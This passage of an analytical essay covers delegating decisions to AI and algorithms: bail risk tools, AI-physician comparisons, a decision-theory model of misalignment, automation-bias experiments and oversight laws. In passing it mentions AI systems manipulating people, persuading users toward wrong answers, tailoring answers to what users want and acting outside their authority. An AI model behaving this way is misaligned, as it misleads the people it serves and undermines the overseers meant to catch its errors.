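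A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced results less favourable to algorithmic advice. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, showed a judge the recommendations of a risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in a random selection of bail hearings. The tool uses nine factors covering age and criminal history, and a fixed formula turns its scores into a recommendation of cash bail or release without payment. The judge's decisions matched the tool's in about 70% of the 943 hearings where the judge did not see its recommendation and about 75% of the 948 where the judge did, but the judge's error rate did not change.

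The researchers also estimated how the tool would have done by itself, although it never decided a case. In the hearings without its advice, judge and tool disagreed 284 times. In 195 of those, the tool recommended cash bail and the judge released the person without it, so we can tell from the record whether the judge was too lenient. In the other 89, the judge required cash bail, so nobody can know what would have happened without it, and the researchers calculated the best and worst possible results. The tool alone made significantly more errors than the judge about failure to appear and about new violent crime. In particular, it tended to recommend cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble.

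The New York and Wisconsin results can both be right because the model and the tool have little in common beyond being called algorithms. Some tools in use are poor. COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts have consulted for over a million defendants, predicts no better than low-paid online workers with little experience of the task, according to *Psychological AI*. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that comparisons between judges and algorithms have given mixed results, and that algorithmic advice has so far had at most modest effects in real courts. The bail studies justify testing a particular system against the particular people it would replace, but not a general preference for algorithms or human judges.

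### Current AI against experts

Recent comparisons of language models with experts often favor the models. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) describes CaBot, an AI system that writes up difficult medical cases in the style of the expert physicians who discuss them in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For 31 cases, five physicians read one diagnosis by the expert and one by CaBot without knowing which was which. They identified the source correctly in only 16 of 62 attempts (26%), below the 50% expected from guessing. They also rated CaBot higher on overall quality, justification, citations and how well the text engaged a learner.

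This is good evidence that CaBot can match experts at writing a case discussion, but weaker evidence that it should be allowed to treat patients. The physicians rated the quality of each text, and a persuasive text can contain a wrong diagnosis. Journals also choose cases for teaching, after somebody has gathered the relevant facts. A list of possible diagnoses also leaves the treatment undecided. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) comes closer to testing a full decision. It uses 60 real outpatient cases and scores nine parts of each answer, including the prescription, the doses and the advice to the patient. A system could do well on the first few parts and still get the dose wrong.

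Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a language model on the Dane County cases and found that replacing the judge with it made decisions worse. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so this is weak evidence about current ones, but it does compare the model and the judge on the decision itself.

### Accuracy, alignment and reach

Even a system that beats the experts at prediction may use its predictions for the wrong purpose. People already accept some of this risk from each other, for example when they hire a financial adviser whose fees they would rather not pay. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask how much misalignment is tolerable. They model a person (the principal) who is deciding whether to delegate to an AI system (the agent), and three things matter:

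- Accuracy is how close the agent's beliefs are to the truth. A belief here is just a probability on which the agent acts.
- Alignment is how closely the agent's aims match the principal's.
- Reach is the range of problems and actions open to the agent, which may be wider than the principal's.

The principal is uncertain about all three. She delegates if she expects to do better that way, given her beliefs about the world and the agent.

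### Delegating every decision

Suppose first that the agent shares the principal's aims and faces the same problems, so that only their beliefs differ. When should she be willing to let it decide anything at all? The answer is a theorem that Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021: she should do so if and only if she *totally trusts* the agent. Total trust means that, for any quantity X and any threshold t, if she learned that the agent expects X to be at least t, she would expect X to be at least t as well. In symbols,

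E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

where E_π is the principal's expectation and E is the agent's.

An example shows why delegating everything requires this condition. Suppose an agent must choose between a project and a guaranteed payment of 5, and picks the project whenever it expects the project to be worth at least 5. If the principal thinks the projects it picks are worth only 4 on average, she expects to lose 1 on average each time it picks one, so she would do better to take the payment herself. A single such gap, on any subject, means there is a decision she should keep. According to the theorem, the converse also holds, so if there is no such gap, she never expects to lose by delegating.

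Herrmann and colleagues give an example with two states of the world, a and b, which the principal considers equally likely. To make it concrete, suppose that a patient has one of two infections. Drug 1 is worth 1 if the infection is a and −1 if it is b, and drug 2 is the reverse. The principal expects 0 from either drug. The agent's beliefs depend on the true state:

| True state | Agent's probability of a | Agent's expected value of drug 1 | Of drug 2 | Agent's choice | Result |
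|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | −0.6 | Drug 1 | 1 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.8 | Drug 2 | 1 |

The agent picks the right drug in both states, so delegating is worth 1 and deciding alone is worth 0. The agent is never certain, but an agent that assigns a probability of 0.8 does not necessarily err 20% of the time.

Now suppose the agent may also have different aims. Herrmann and colleagues prove that delegating every decision is then rational only if the agent is close to perfectly aligned with the principal. Whenever the principal would prefer one act to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer it too. (The proof assumes, among other technical conditions, that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and aims.) The reasoning is similar to the case of the project and the payment. If the two would still disagree about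 even one pair of acts, someone can construct a problem in which only that disagreement matters, and delegating that problem is a mistake.

The result is strong because "every decision" includes all these constructed problems. It is a reason against handing all of a government's decisions to one system, but it has very little bearing on a bank that wants help with loans, because the bank will never face most of the problems the theorem covers.

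### Delegating one kind of decision

With a narrower range of decisions, differences in aims matter only if they change what the agent does. Another of Herrmann and colleagues' examples shows this well. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and get 0. Opening is worth 2 on average, so by herself she always opens it. Bob learns one of the two values that the box does not contain, which is useful, but he also gets a private bonus or penalty for opening it. In the original example this is either +4 or −3, with equal chances. Working out Alice's average payoff for different biases, including some that are not in the original, gives:

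| Who decides | When the box stays closed | Alice's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Never | 2.00 |
| Bob, no bias | When he has ruled out the 8 | 2.33 |
| Bob, bias of +0.5 | When he has ruled out the 8 | 2.33 |
| Bob, bias of +4 | Never | 2.00 |
| Bob, bias of −3 | Unless he has ruled out the −5 | 1.83 |
| Bob, +4 or −3 at even odds | Depends on the bias | 1.92 |

In the original example, Alice should keep the decision, since 1.92 is less than 2. But a Bob with a bias of +0.5 is as good for her as an unbiased one, even though his aims differ from hers. For this box, any bias between −1.5 and +1 is harmless. A box with different contents would have a different range, so tolerance for misalignment in one context doesn't carry over to another.

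The same goes for disagreements about facts. Suppose the principal will only ask the agent about bets on rain. The agent reports a 60% chance of rain on days when it will rain and 40% on days when it won't. The principal knows these forecasts are far too cautious. The agent will turn down some bets that she would take if she knew its forecast. She still never expects to lose by letting it choose, because without the forecast she would turn those bets down too.

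Whether it is rational to delegate can depend on which options each party has, even if their beliefs and aims are identical. Herrmann and colleagues imagine that Alice has access to three boxes worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average, while Bob has access to those and two more worth 2.5 and 5. Each opens a box only if it isn't expected to lose money. If every available box is equally likely to come up, Alice averages 0.67 and Bob 1.90, so she could pay Bob a fee of 1 each time to act for her and still gain. But even an accurate and well-aligned agent can be a bad choice if delegating to it exposes the principal to worse problems. An AI system, for example, may have options that people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation, or may get into automated negotiations with much more at stake.

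### What the stakes change

In the two-drug example, the wrong choice does as much harm as the right one does good, but high-stakes decisions are rarely so balanced. The following arithmetic extends the example and does not come from Herrmann and colleagues.

Suppose that a right choice pays 1 and a wrong one costs L, where L is at least 1. The principal can also decline to act, which pays 0. By herself she can only guess, so she would expect (1 − L)/2, which is never better than declining. The agent is wrong with probability q. Delegating is then worth

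(1 − q) × 1 − q × L = 1 − q(1 + L)

which is more than 0 only if q is below 1/(1 + L).

| Cost of a wrong choice (L) | Delegate only if the error rate is below | Test cases without an error needed to show this |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 10 | about 9% | 32 |
| 100 | about 1% | 302 |

The last column shows how many tests in a row an agent would have to pass before luck became an implausible explanation. An agent whose error rate is exactly at the limit would pass that many less than 5% of the time, assuming the tests are independent and resemble the real decisions. As the stakes rise, the principal needs a more reliable agent and much more evidence that it is reliable.

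Real systems can fall between these limits. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of 46 physicians making dermatological judgements, the model was right on 86.4% of the questions eligible for the experiment. An error rate of 13.6% would justify delegation only if the harm from a wrong answer were less than about 6.4 times the benefit of a right one. That might hold for choosing a moisturiser, but hardly for deciding to ignore a possible melanoma. A physician who caught the errors would lower the rate, but the study's title suggests that physicians can't be relied on to do so.

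When the stakes are high, uncertainty about an agent's reliability is a reason not to delegate to it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a system errs in one case in a thousand and a 10% chance that it errs in one case in five, perhaps because it pursues the wrong aim in situations that nobody tested. Its expected error rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. That is low enough to justify delegating if L is 10 but too high if L is 100, even though the system is very probably excellent.

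High stakes are a weaker argument for keeping a human in charge than people often suppose. If the principal decided herself with error rate p, her expected payoff would be 1 − p(1 + L), so the agent would be the better choice whenever its error rate q is less than p, however large L is. When L is 100, a person who errs 5% of the time shouldn't be deciding either. High stakes favour declining, or waiting until someone knows more. A bail judge can't do that, since sending the defendant home and keeping them in jail are both decisions. In that case it makes sense to compare the judge's errors with the machine's, weighting each kind of error by the harm it does.

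Those weights are a matter of values. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make this point about risk scores, where someone has to decide whether a 20% or a 45% chance of reoffending counts as high. Measuring only accuracy hides this choice. If fewer than 5% of defendants reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is over 95% accurate but identifies none of the people who will.

### What the calculation leaves out

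Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties have consistent probabilities and preferences and always maximise expected value. They accept that this rarely holds in practice, especially for AI systems built on neural networks, whose preferences may shift with context. They treat the model as a benchmark and argue that if broad delegation is hard to justify with agents this consistent, it will be harder with real ones. This argument is reasonable for the theorems about delegating everything, but it is less reassuring about delegating one kind of decision, because a system whose aims shift with context may behave well in every context where it has been measured but badly in others.

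They also consider a principal who learns by experience, delegating some decisions and keeping others until she sees which works better. They point out that this becomes less useful as the stakes rise, for the same reason that Wiener's machine could not learn from real wars.

The model includes only the principal's payoffs, which may be its most serious omission for public decisions. For example, suppose a benefits agency lets software stop payments it flags as fraudulent. Stopping a fraudulent payment saves the agency 1 unit. Stopping a legitimate one costs the agency 1 unit in corrections and the claimant 20 in rent arrears and debt. If 10% of the flags are wrong, the agency gains an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per flag. With claimants' losses included, the average flag is worth 0.9 − 2.1 = −1.2. Delegating is therefore rational for the agency but bad policy, even if the software is perfectly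 aligned with the agency.

Delegation has several other drawbacks that q and L don't include unless someone adds them. Tomašev and colleagues point out that closely monitoring a high-consequence task may cost so much that a human becomes the cheaper choice. They also warn that current models are often confident when they are wrong, which makes it harder to judge how much to trust them. An error repeated across thousands of cases may do more damage than the same number of separate errors. A lower error rate also doesn't weaken the right to an explanation, which was the best argument for the IBM maxim.

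### Good decisions with bad results

Under the formula, whether delegating is reasonable or reckless depends on what the principal could expect when she delegated, regardless of how the delegation turns out.

Suppose L is 100 and there is good evidence that a system errs in 0.5% of cases. Delegating to it is worth 1 − 0.005 × 101, or about 0.5, so it is a good choice if declining is the only alternative. On average, one in every 200 delegated decisions will still end in a large loss. The person who delegated such a decision would have done nothing wrong, provided that the 0.5% came from proper tests and she had counted the interests of the people who bore the loss.

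When someone delegates a decision to a system, the relevant error rate is the one she would have had reason to expect after as much checking as the stakes warranted. Her belief that the system was reliable is not a defense by itself. If it were, the people Wiener called lazy would have the best excuse, since someone who never asks about errors may sincerely expect none.

With the same stakes and an error rate of 5%, delegating is worth about −4, which makes it reckless even though it will turn out well 19 times out of 20. Someone who keeps delegating is more likely than not to get through 13 decisions in a row without an error, which is long enough for delegating to become a habit.

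## Why human review misses errors, and what the law asks of it

When a system has been right many times in a row, people get used to accepting its answers. The usual protection against this is human review, which laws in Europe and the United States now require for some decisions. These laws are based on the assumption that a competent person will notice and correct a wrong answer. Experiments since the 1990s show that reviewers do this less often than one would hope, and that they also replace some right answers with wrong ones.

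### What a check costs and what it adds

Checking takes effort, and most checks find nothing. Suppose a system is wrong in a fraction q of cases and a careful check catches a fraction d of those errors. An error that gets through costs L, and the check itself costs c. The check is worth making only if

q × d × L > c

If an error at a benefits office takes 20 hours to correct and a check catches half of all errors, then a check saves 12 minutes on average when the system errs in 2% of cases (0.02 × 0.5 × 20 hours), so a ten-minute check is worthwhile. When the system errs in 1% of cases, the same check saves only six minutes, which is less than it takes. A caseworker who checks less as the system improves may therefore be acting sensibly. But she may also be ignoring losses that fall on other people. If claimants bear most of the loss and her manager judges her by how many files she closes,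 an error does her almost no harm, so checking is never worth her time.

A reviewer can also overrule the system when it is right. If this happens in a fraction f of the cases where the system was right, the error rate after review is

q(1 − d) + (1 − q)f

For a reviewer who catches half of the errors and wrongly overrules 2% of the right answers, this gives:

| System's error rate | Errors the reviewer misses | Errors the reviewer adds | Error rate after review |
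|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.0% | 1.6% | 11.6% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| 2% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

The same reviewer helps greatly when the system is poor but does harm when it is good. However, this calculation treats all errors as equally bad. A reviewer who catches disastrous errors and adds trivial ones may be worth having even in the case shown in the last row.

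### Bainbridge's ironies

These calculations assume that a reviewer's skill stays the same. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation gradually weakens it. She was writing about chemical plants and flight decks, where engineers automated the routine work because they thought human operators were unreliable. The engineers left the operators the tasks they hadn't worked out how to automate, which usually included handling emergencies.

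An operator who takes over in an emergency needs to be more skilled than average, because something unusual has gone wrong. But physical skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge less easily if they rarely need it. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may no longer be good at running it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

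The operator also lacks a feel for the current situation. In plants run by hand, operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't do this and must act on very little information. In terms of Wiener's argument about time, automation makes a person take longer to understand the problem.

Bainbridge thought it was hardly possible for people to watch for faults. Studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that was given the decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, since the person watching has no good standard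 for rejecting one.

She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them practice on simulators. Where failures happen within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

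The argument about practice applies directly to office work. A loan officer who only signs recommendations gets no practice in judging applicants, and someone hired to sign them may never have had any. The half-hour limit, however, comes from people watching displays, so it is only indirect evidence about people reading files. And unlike someone steadying a chemical reaction, a loan officer can put a difficult file aside until tomorrow.

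### Omissions and commissions

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that measured the problem. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to the American space agency NASA. Eighty students performed a simplified flying task in which they kept a symbol on a moving target, watched gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

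Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a false instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Psychologists call these omission errors. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions (65%), although the instruments contradicted them. These are commission errors, and all but one of these students made at least one.

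The students estimated that the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. So people can rely too much on a system, and fail to check for its errors, even when they underestimate its accuracy.

Experienced pilots can behave the same way, Aviation Today (2000) reported in its coverage of the research. In a simulated flight, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that this warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

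Students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it, though people who cite the experiment often leave this out. The aid gained them about 11.2 correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and lost them about 6.2 on the 12 events where it failed. If every event matters equally, the aid is worth having. If a mistake on one of the 12 does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, they would be better off without it. Whether an aid like this is safe therefore depends on what happens when it fails, which an overall score doesn't show.

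### Nurses with good and bad predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, who study how people work with machines at Ohio State University, describe their experiment on this problem in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). They showed ten historical intensive-care cases to 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, who rated how concerned they were about each patient. Every case included vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, participants also saw an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI notes on the relevant data, both or neither.

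The researchers measured how well participants' ratings separated emergencies from other cases. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of 100% means that the ratings no longer separated the two groups, and a larger fall means that participants were more worried about the other patients than about the emergencies.

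The algorithm did badly on some cases that participants found easy by themselves, and its misleading predictions led them to misjudge these cases too. The notes had little effect, even when they pointed to data that didn't support the prediction. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo said that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

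Morey and colleagues' follow-up analysis suggests that participants couldn't reliably tell good predictions from bad ones, and that the predictions changed how they thought about the patient. The researchers do not think participants were lazy or had deliberately left the decision to the AI. The remedy depends on why a reviewer missed the error. A reviewer may fail to look at the contrary evidence, may look at it and discount it, or may look at it without taking it in. Giving reviewers more time helps mainly with the first problem.

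Most of the participants were undergraduates, and no patient's life depended on their answers. The worst figures also come from the most misleading predictions, which a good system would seldom make. They show how badly a team can do when the system is at its worst, but are little evidence of how well it does on average.

### Whether the pair beats either one alone

Human review would be easy to justify if a person and a machine together did better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the usual spread of the scores. A g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

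On average, the human-AI combination did better than the human alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when the human was stronger (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

One of the experiments in the analysis shows the split well, because it used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

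| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews can't tell which of the AI's answers to reject, so their corrections do more harm than good. The earlier arithmetic shows the same pattern, because a more accurate system leaves reviewers fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to change by mistake.

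A newer analysis found the same loss, although *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people can supervise capable AI, notes that the loss disappears from the earlier results if one counts only the studies from 2022 and 2023. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The combination again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35).

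The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results because most of the experiments didn't test the AI alone. AI agents also found and read the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis is useful support for the 2024 result but would be weak evidence on its own.

The 2024 analysis found that explaining the AI's answers made no significant difference, while the 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. Both give some support to having the person and the AI handle different parts of a task. The 2024 result came from only three experiments and was not significant. The 2026 analysis found a significant link, but it was a correlation across different studies.

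Neither analysis shows that institutions should abolish review where the AI is stronger. Most of the experiments measured average performance. A hospital may accept a slightly lower average to avoid a few terrible errors if its reviewers catch them, but the nursing experiment is a reason to test whether they do.

### Advice from language models

A language model can add arguments and references to its recommendation, which the reviewer can check but may also be persuaded by. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, the dermatology study from the previous section, looked at the effect of references. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw the answer from a system called CORA with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer.

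The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. That is a large gain, but CORA, with its 86.4%, would probably have scored a little higher alone. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their right answer in 31 of these. They did so in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought no source supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

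Citations generally helped physicians check CORA's answers, which were right much more often when physicians judged that a source supported them. But physicians were most at risk of accepting a wrong answer when they had looked at the evidence and found it convincing. The experiment didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so the wrong answers that appeared to have support may have been more plausible to begin with. It also used exam questions rather than real patient cases.

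*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 difficult questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each. For the first four discussions, the researchers told the model to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. They used the fifth to measure how much participants still trusted the model.

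When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, models that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and models that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the always-right models persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong models 48%, so a better record did not make a model more persuasive. With feedback, participants' trust mostly started high and fell when the model proved wrong.

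These questions were hard for the participants, who could rarely tell that the model was wrong. A physician or loan officer knows more about their own work, but many high-stakes decisions, such as refusing a loan, provide feedback years later or never. Jones and colleagues used only five conversations, so their study doesn't show what happens after five hundred, but without feedback people probably wouldn't learn to do better.

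### People also reject good advice

The evidence so far suggests that people trust machines too much, but an older study found that they can also trust them too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. They forgave a person more easily than a model for similar errors.

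More recent work also finds reluctance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of research on human judgement and AI, cites a 2023 study in which people discounted correct AI advice. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) offered 121 people a choice of AI advisers for everyday moral dilemmas. People turned down every adviser 12% of the time when they would only consult one, and 38% of the time when the adviser would act for them. The tasks were hypothetical, so this measures what people say they would hand over, and delegation by habit can happen without anybody making that choice.

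The same people can both reject good advice and accept bad advice. In the dermatology study, the physician was wrong and CORA was right in 171 decisions. The physicians switched to the right answer in 110 of them and rejected the good advice in the other 61, or 36%. They also gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 17 of the 48 decisions described above, or 35%. These physicians needed a better way to tell which of CORA's answers to trust, because telling them to trust it less would probably have made them accept less bad advice but reject more good advice.

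In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even by a small amount. Being able to override a system can therefore make people more comfortable with it without giving them much control over it.

### Making people think first

The best-known remedy for over-reliance is cognitive forcing, in which software makes people think before they accept an answer. They may have to record their own decision first, ask for the recommendation, or wait for it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested these designs on 199 people and found that they reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing a recommendation and an explanation, but did not eliminate it. People least liked the designs that helped them most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited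 most. Jones and colleagues similarly found that such people were best at resisting a persuasive model.

Physicians in the dermatology study still over-relied on CORA even though they all had to commit to an answer before seeing CORA's, which is one of the standard forcing designs. They abandoned a right answer in about a third of the cases where CORA was wrong. The study had no group that saw CORA's answer first, so nobody knows how much worse the physicians would have done that way.

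Another approach is to make the evidence easier to reach. Warren and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which people opened at least one of a language model's cited sources only 22% to 28% of the time. In a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, they therefore placed the source documents inside the tool, one click away. Participants named the documents as their most useful source of information, whether or not the AI was right.

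In their pilot sessions, where people had unlimited time, participants often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore set a five-minute limit for each claim and asked participants whether to use the AI's prediction, instead of whether the claim was true. The pilot was tiny, but it shows a drawback of these remedies. A person with enough time and evidence may redo the whole task, and an institution that bought the system to save time will not want that.

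Giving reviewers feedback may cost less. An institution could mix cases with known answers into a reviewer's work, include wrong recommendations in some of them, and tell the reviewer immediately afterwards whether they judged correctly. This would also measure d and f, which few institutions know. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers which cases were tests should reduce that danger, but this would also need testing.

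### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. In these cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result, unless a law authorises the decision and provides its own safeguards.

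Because the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a bank could try to escape it by having an officer sign each recommendation. European data protection authorities objected to this early on. Under their guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, so a token gesture doesn't count.

On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it worked, but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and the bank made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws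 strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, people would be left without protection, because the agency would say it hadn't decided and the bank couldn't explain the score.

This is the same idea of delegation as in the example of the loan officer who signs everything. The court looked at what determined the outcome in practice and gave little weight to who formally had the last word. But it didn't say how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as the decision. A rule based on reliance can also reward disagreement regardless of its quality. A bank whose officers overrule 3% of scores could claim that the officers really decide, even if their overrides are worse than the scores.

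Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since May 2018. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it so that a company could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

### Laws that describe the reviewer

Newer rules specify in more detail what the reviewer must be able to do. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, decide not to use the system, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

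These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas such as credit, hiring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

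The clause on automation bias relies on awareness, which is a weak remedy. The students in Skitka's study knew their aid could fail, and even overestimated how often, yet they followed most of its false instructions. In AI Frontiers, Morey and colleagues object that Article 14 requires oversight without accounting for how AI changes the overseer's judgement.

California's privacy regulations, in effect since 1 January 2026, define how much human involvement keeps a decision from counting as automated. The person must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. When a serious decision about matters such as loans, housing, jobs or health care counts as automated, the business must tell people beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. For example, a business doesn't have to offer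 an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Businesses already using such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

Arizona has a narrower law, in force since 1 July 2026. When a health insurer wants to refuse a claim or a treatment as medically unnecessary, a medical director must review the case individually. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. California has required a qualified clinician to make such decisions since January 2025.

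Under either state's rules, the bank officer who signs after a few seconds would not count as a reviewer if her job were covered, but it is much harder to prove how she works. An insurer can document that its director had the right qualifications and opened every file, but the nursing and dermatology experiments show that a qualified person can read the file and still follow a wrong answer. None of these laws sets the share of a system's errors that a reviewer must catch.

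The weakest of these rules covers the most serious decision, whether to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should maintain control over that decision. Their affirmation is a political statement, not a treaty, and it neither defines its terms nor provides a way to verify compliance. It rules out the machine Wiener feared, which would launch weapons by itself, but doesn't cover a machine that warns a president that missiles are arriving and recommends a response with a few minutes left to decide. A president who accepted the recommendation would satisfy the statement, but would have less time than the participants in any of these experiments to find out whether the machine was wrong.

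### Does required review do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that they can be worse than useless. He first argues that people cannot do what the policies expect of them, and the evidence in this section gives that claim a good deal of support. He also argues that the policies therefore make bad systems look acceptable. An agency can answer any criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the human who checks it, and can buy a system that nobody would have allowed to decide alone. It can also blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

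Green wanted to move the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision at all and produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then examine the plan and approve or reject it.

The second claim is harder to prove than the first, because it depends on what agencies would do without the rule. Some would drop a doubtful system, but others would run it without human review, and the people affected would lose whatever protection a poor reviewer gives. Several welfare agencies have wrongly cut off payments while staff were nominally in charge, but that doesn't show the agencies would have been more careful if the law had never mentioned human review.

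The best reply to Green is that "human review" covers two jobs. One is to approve a stream of recommendations before they take effect, where errors are rare and nothing marks them out. The other is to hear an appeal from someone who says the decision is wrong. Most of the experiments here resemble the first job, and the earlier formula shows why appeals are easier.

Suppose a system errs in 2% of cases, and half of the people it wrongs appeal, along with 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 decisions, 200 are wrong and lead to 100 appeals, while 9,800 are right and lead to 490. About 17% of the appeals then concern a real error, compared with 2% of all cases. The reviewer who raised this system's error rate from 2% to 3% by checking every case would lower it by hearing only the appeals, because she would correct 50 errors and add about 10. The appellant may also give her facts that the system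 never had and a reason to doubt its answer.

This supports the parts of Article 22 and the California regulations that let people contest a decision, and it answers the objection that people are owed reasons in their own case. It doesn't support requiring a person to sign off on every file. Appeals also fail when people don't know that a system judged them, can't wait, or don't know that the answer was wrong. A patient whom the software marks as low risk will not appeal, and nobody has time to appeal a nuclear launch. For those decisions the check has to work beforehand, and Green seems right to demand evidence that it does.

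## How an AI system's own decisions go wrong

A system's answers are easier to check if the reviewer knows how the system tends to go wrong. A bad answer can have at least four causes. People may have set the wrong goal or asked the wrong question. The system may have learned a pattern that fails on new cases, adapted its answer to what a user seemed to want, or acted outside its authority. Several of these can contribute to the same decision.

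### A wrong goal

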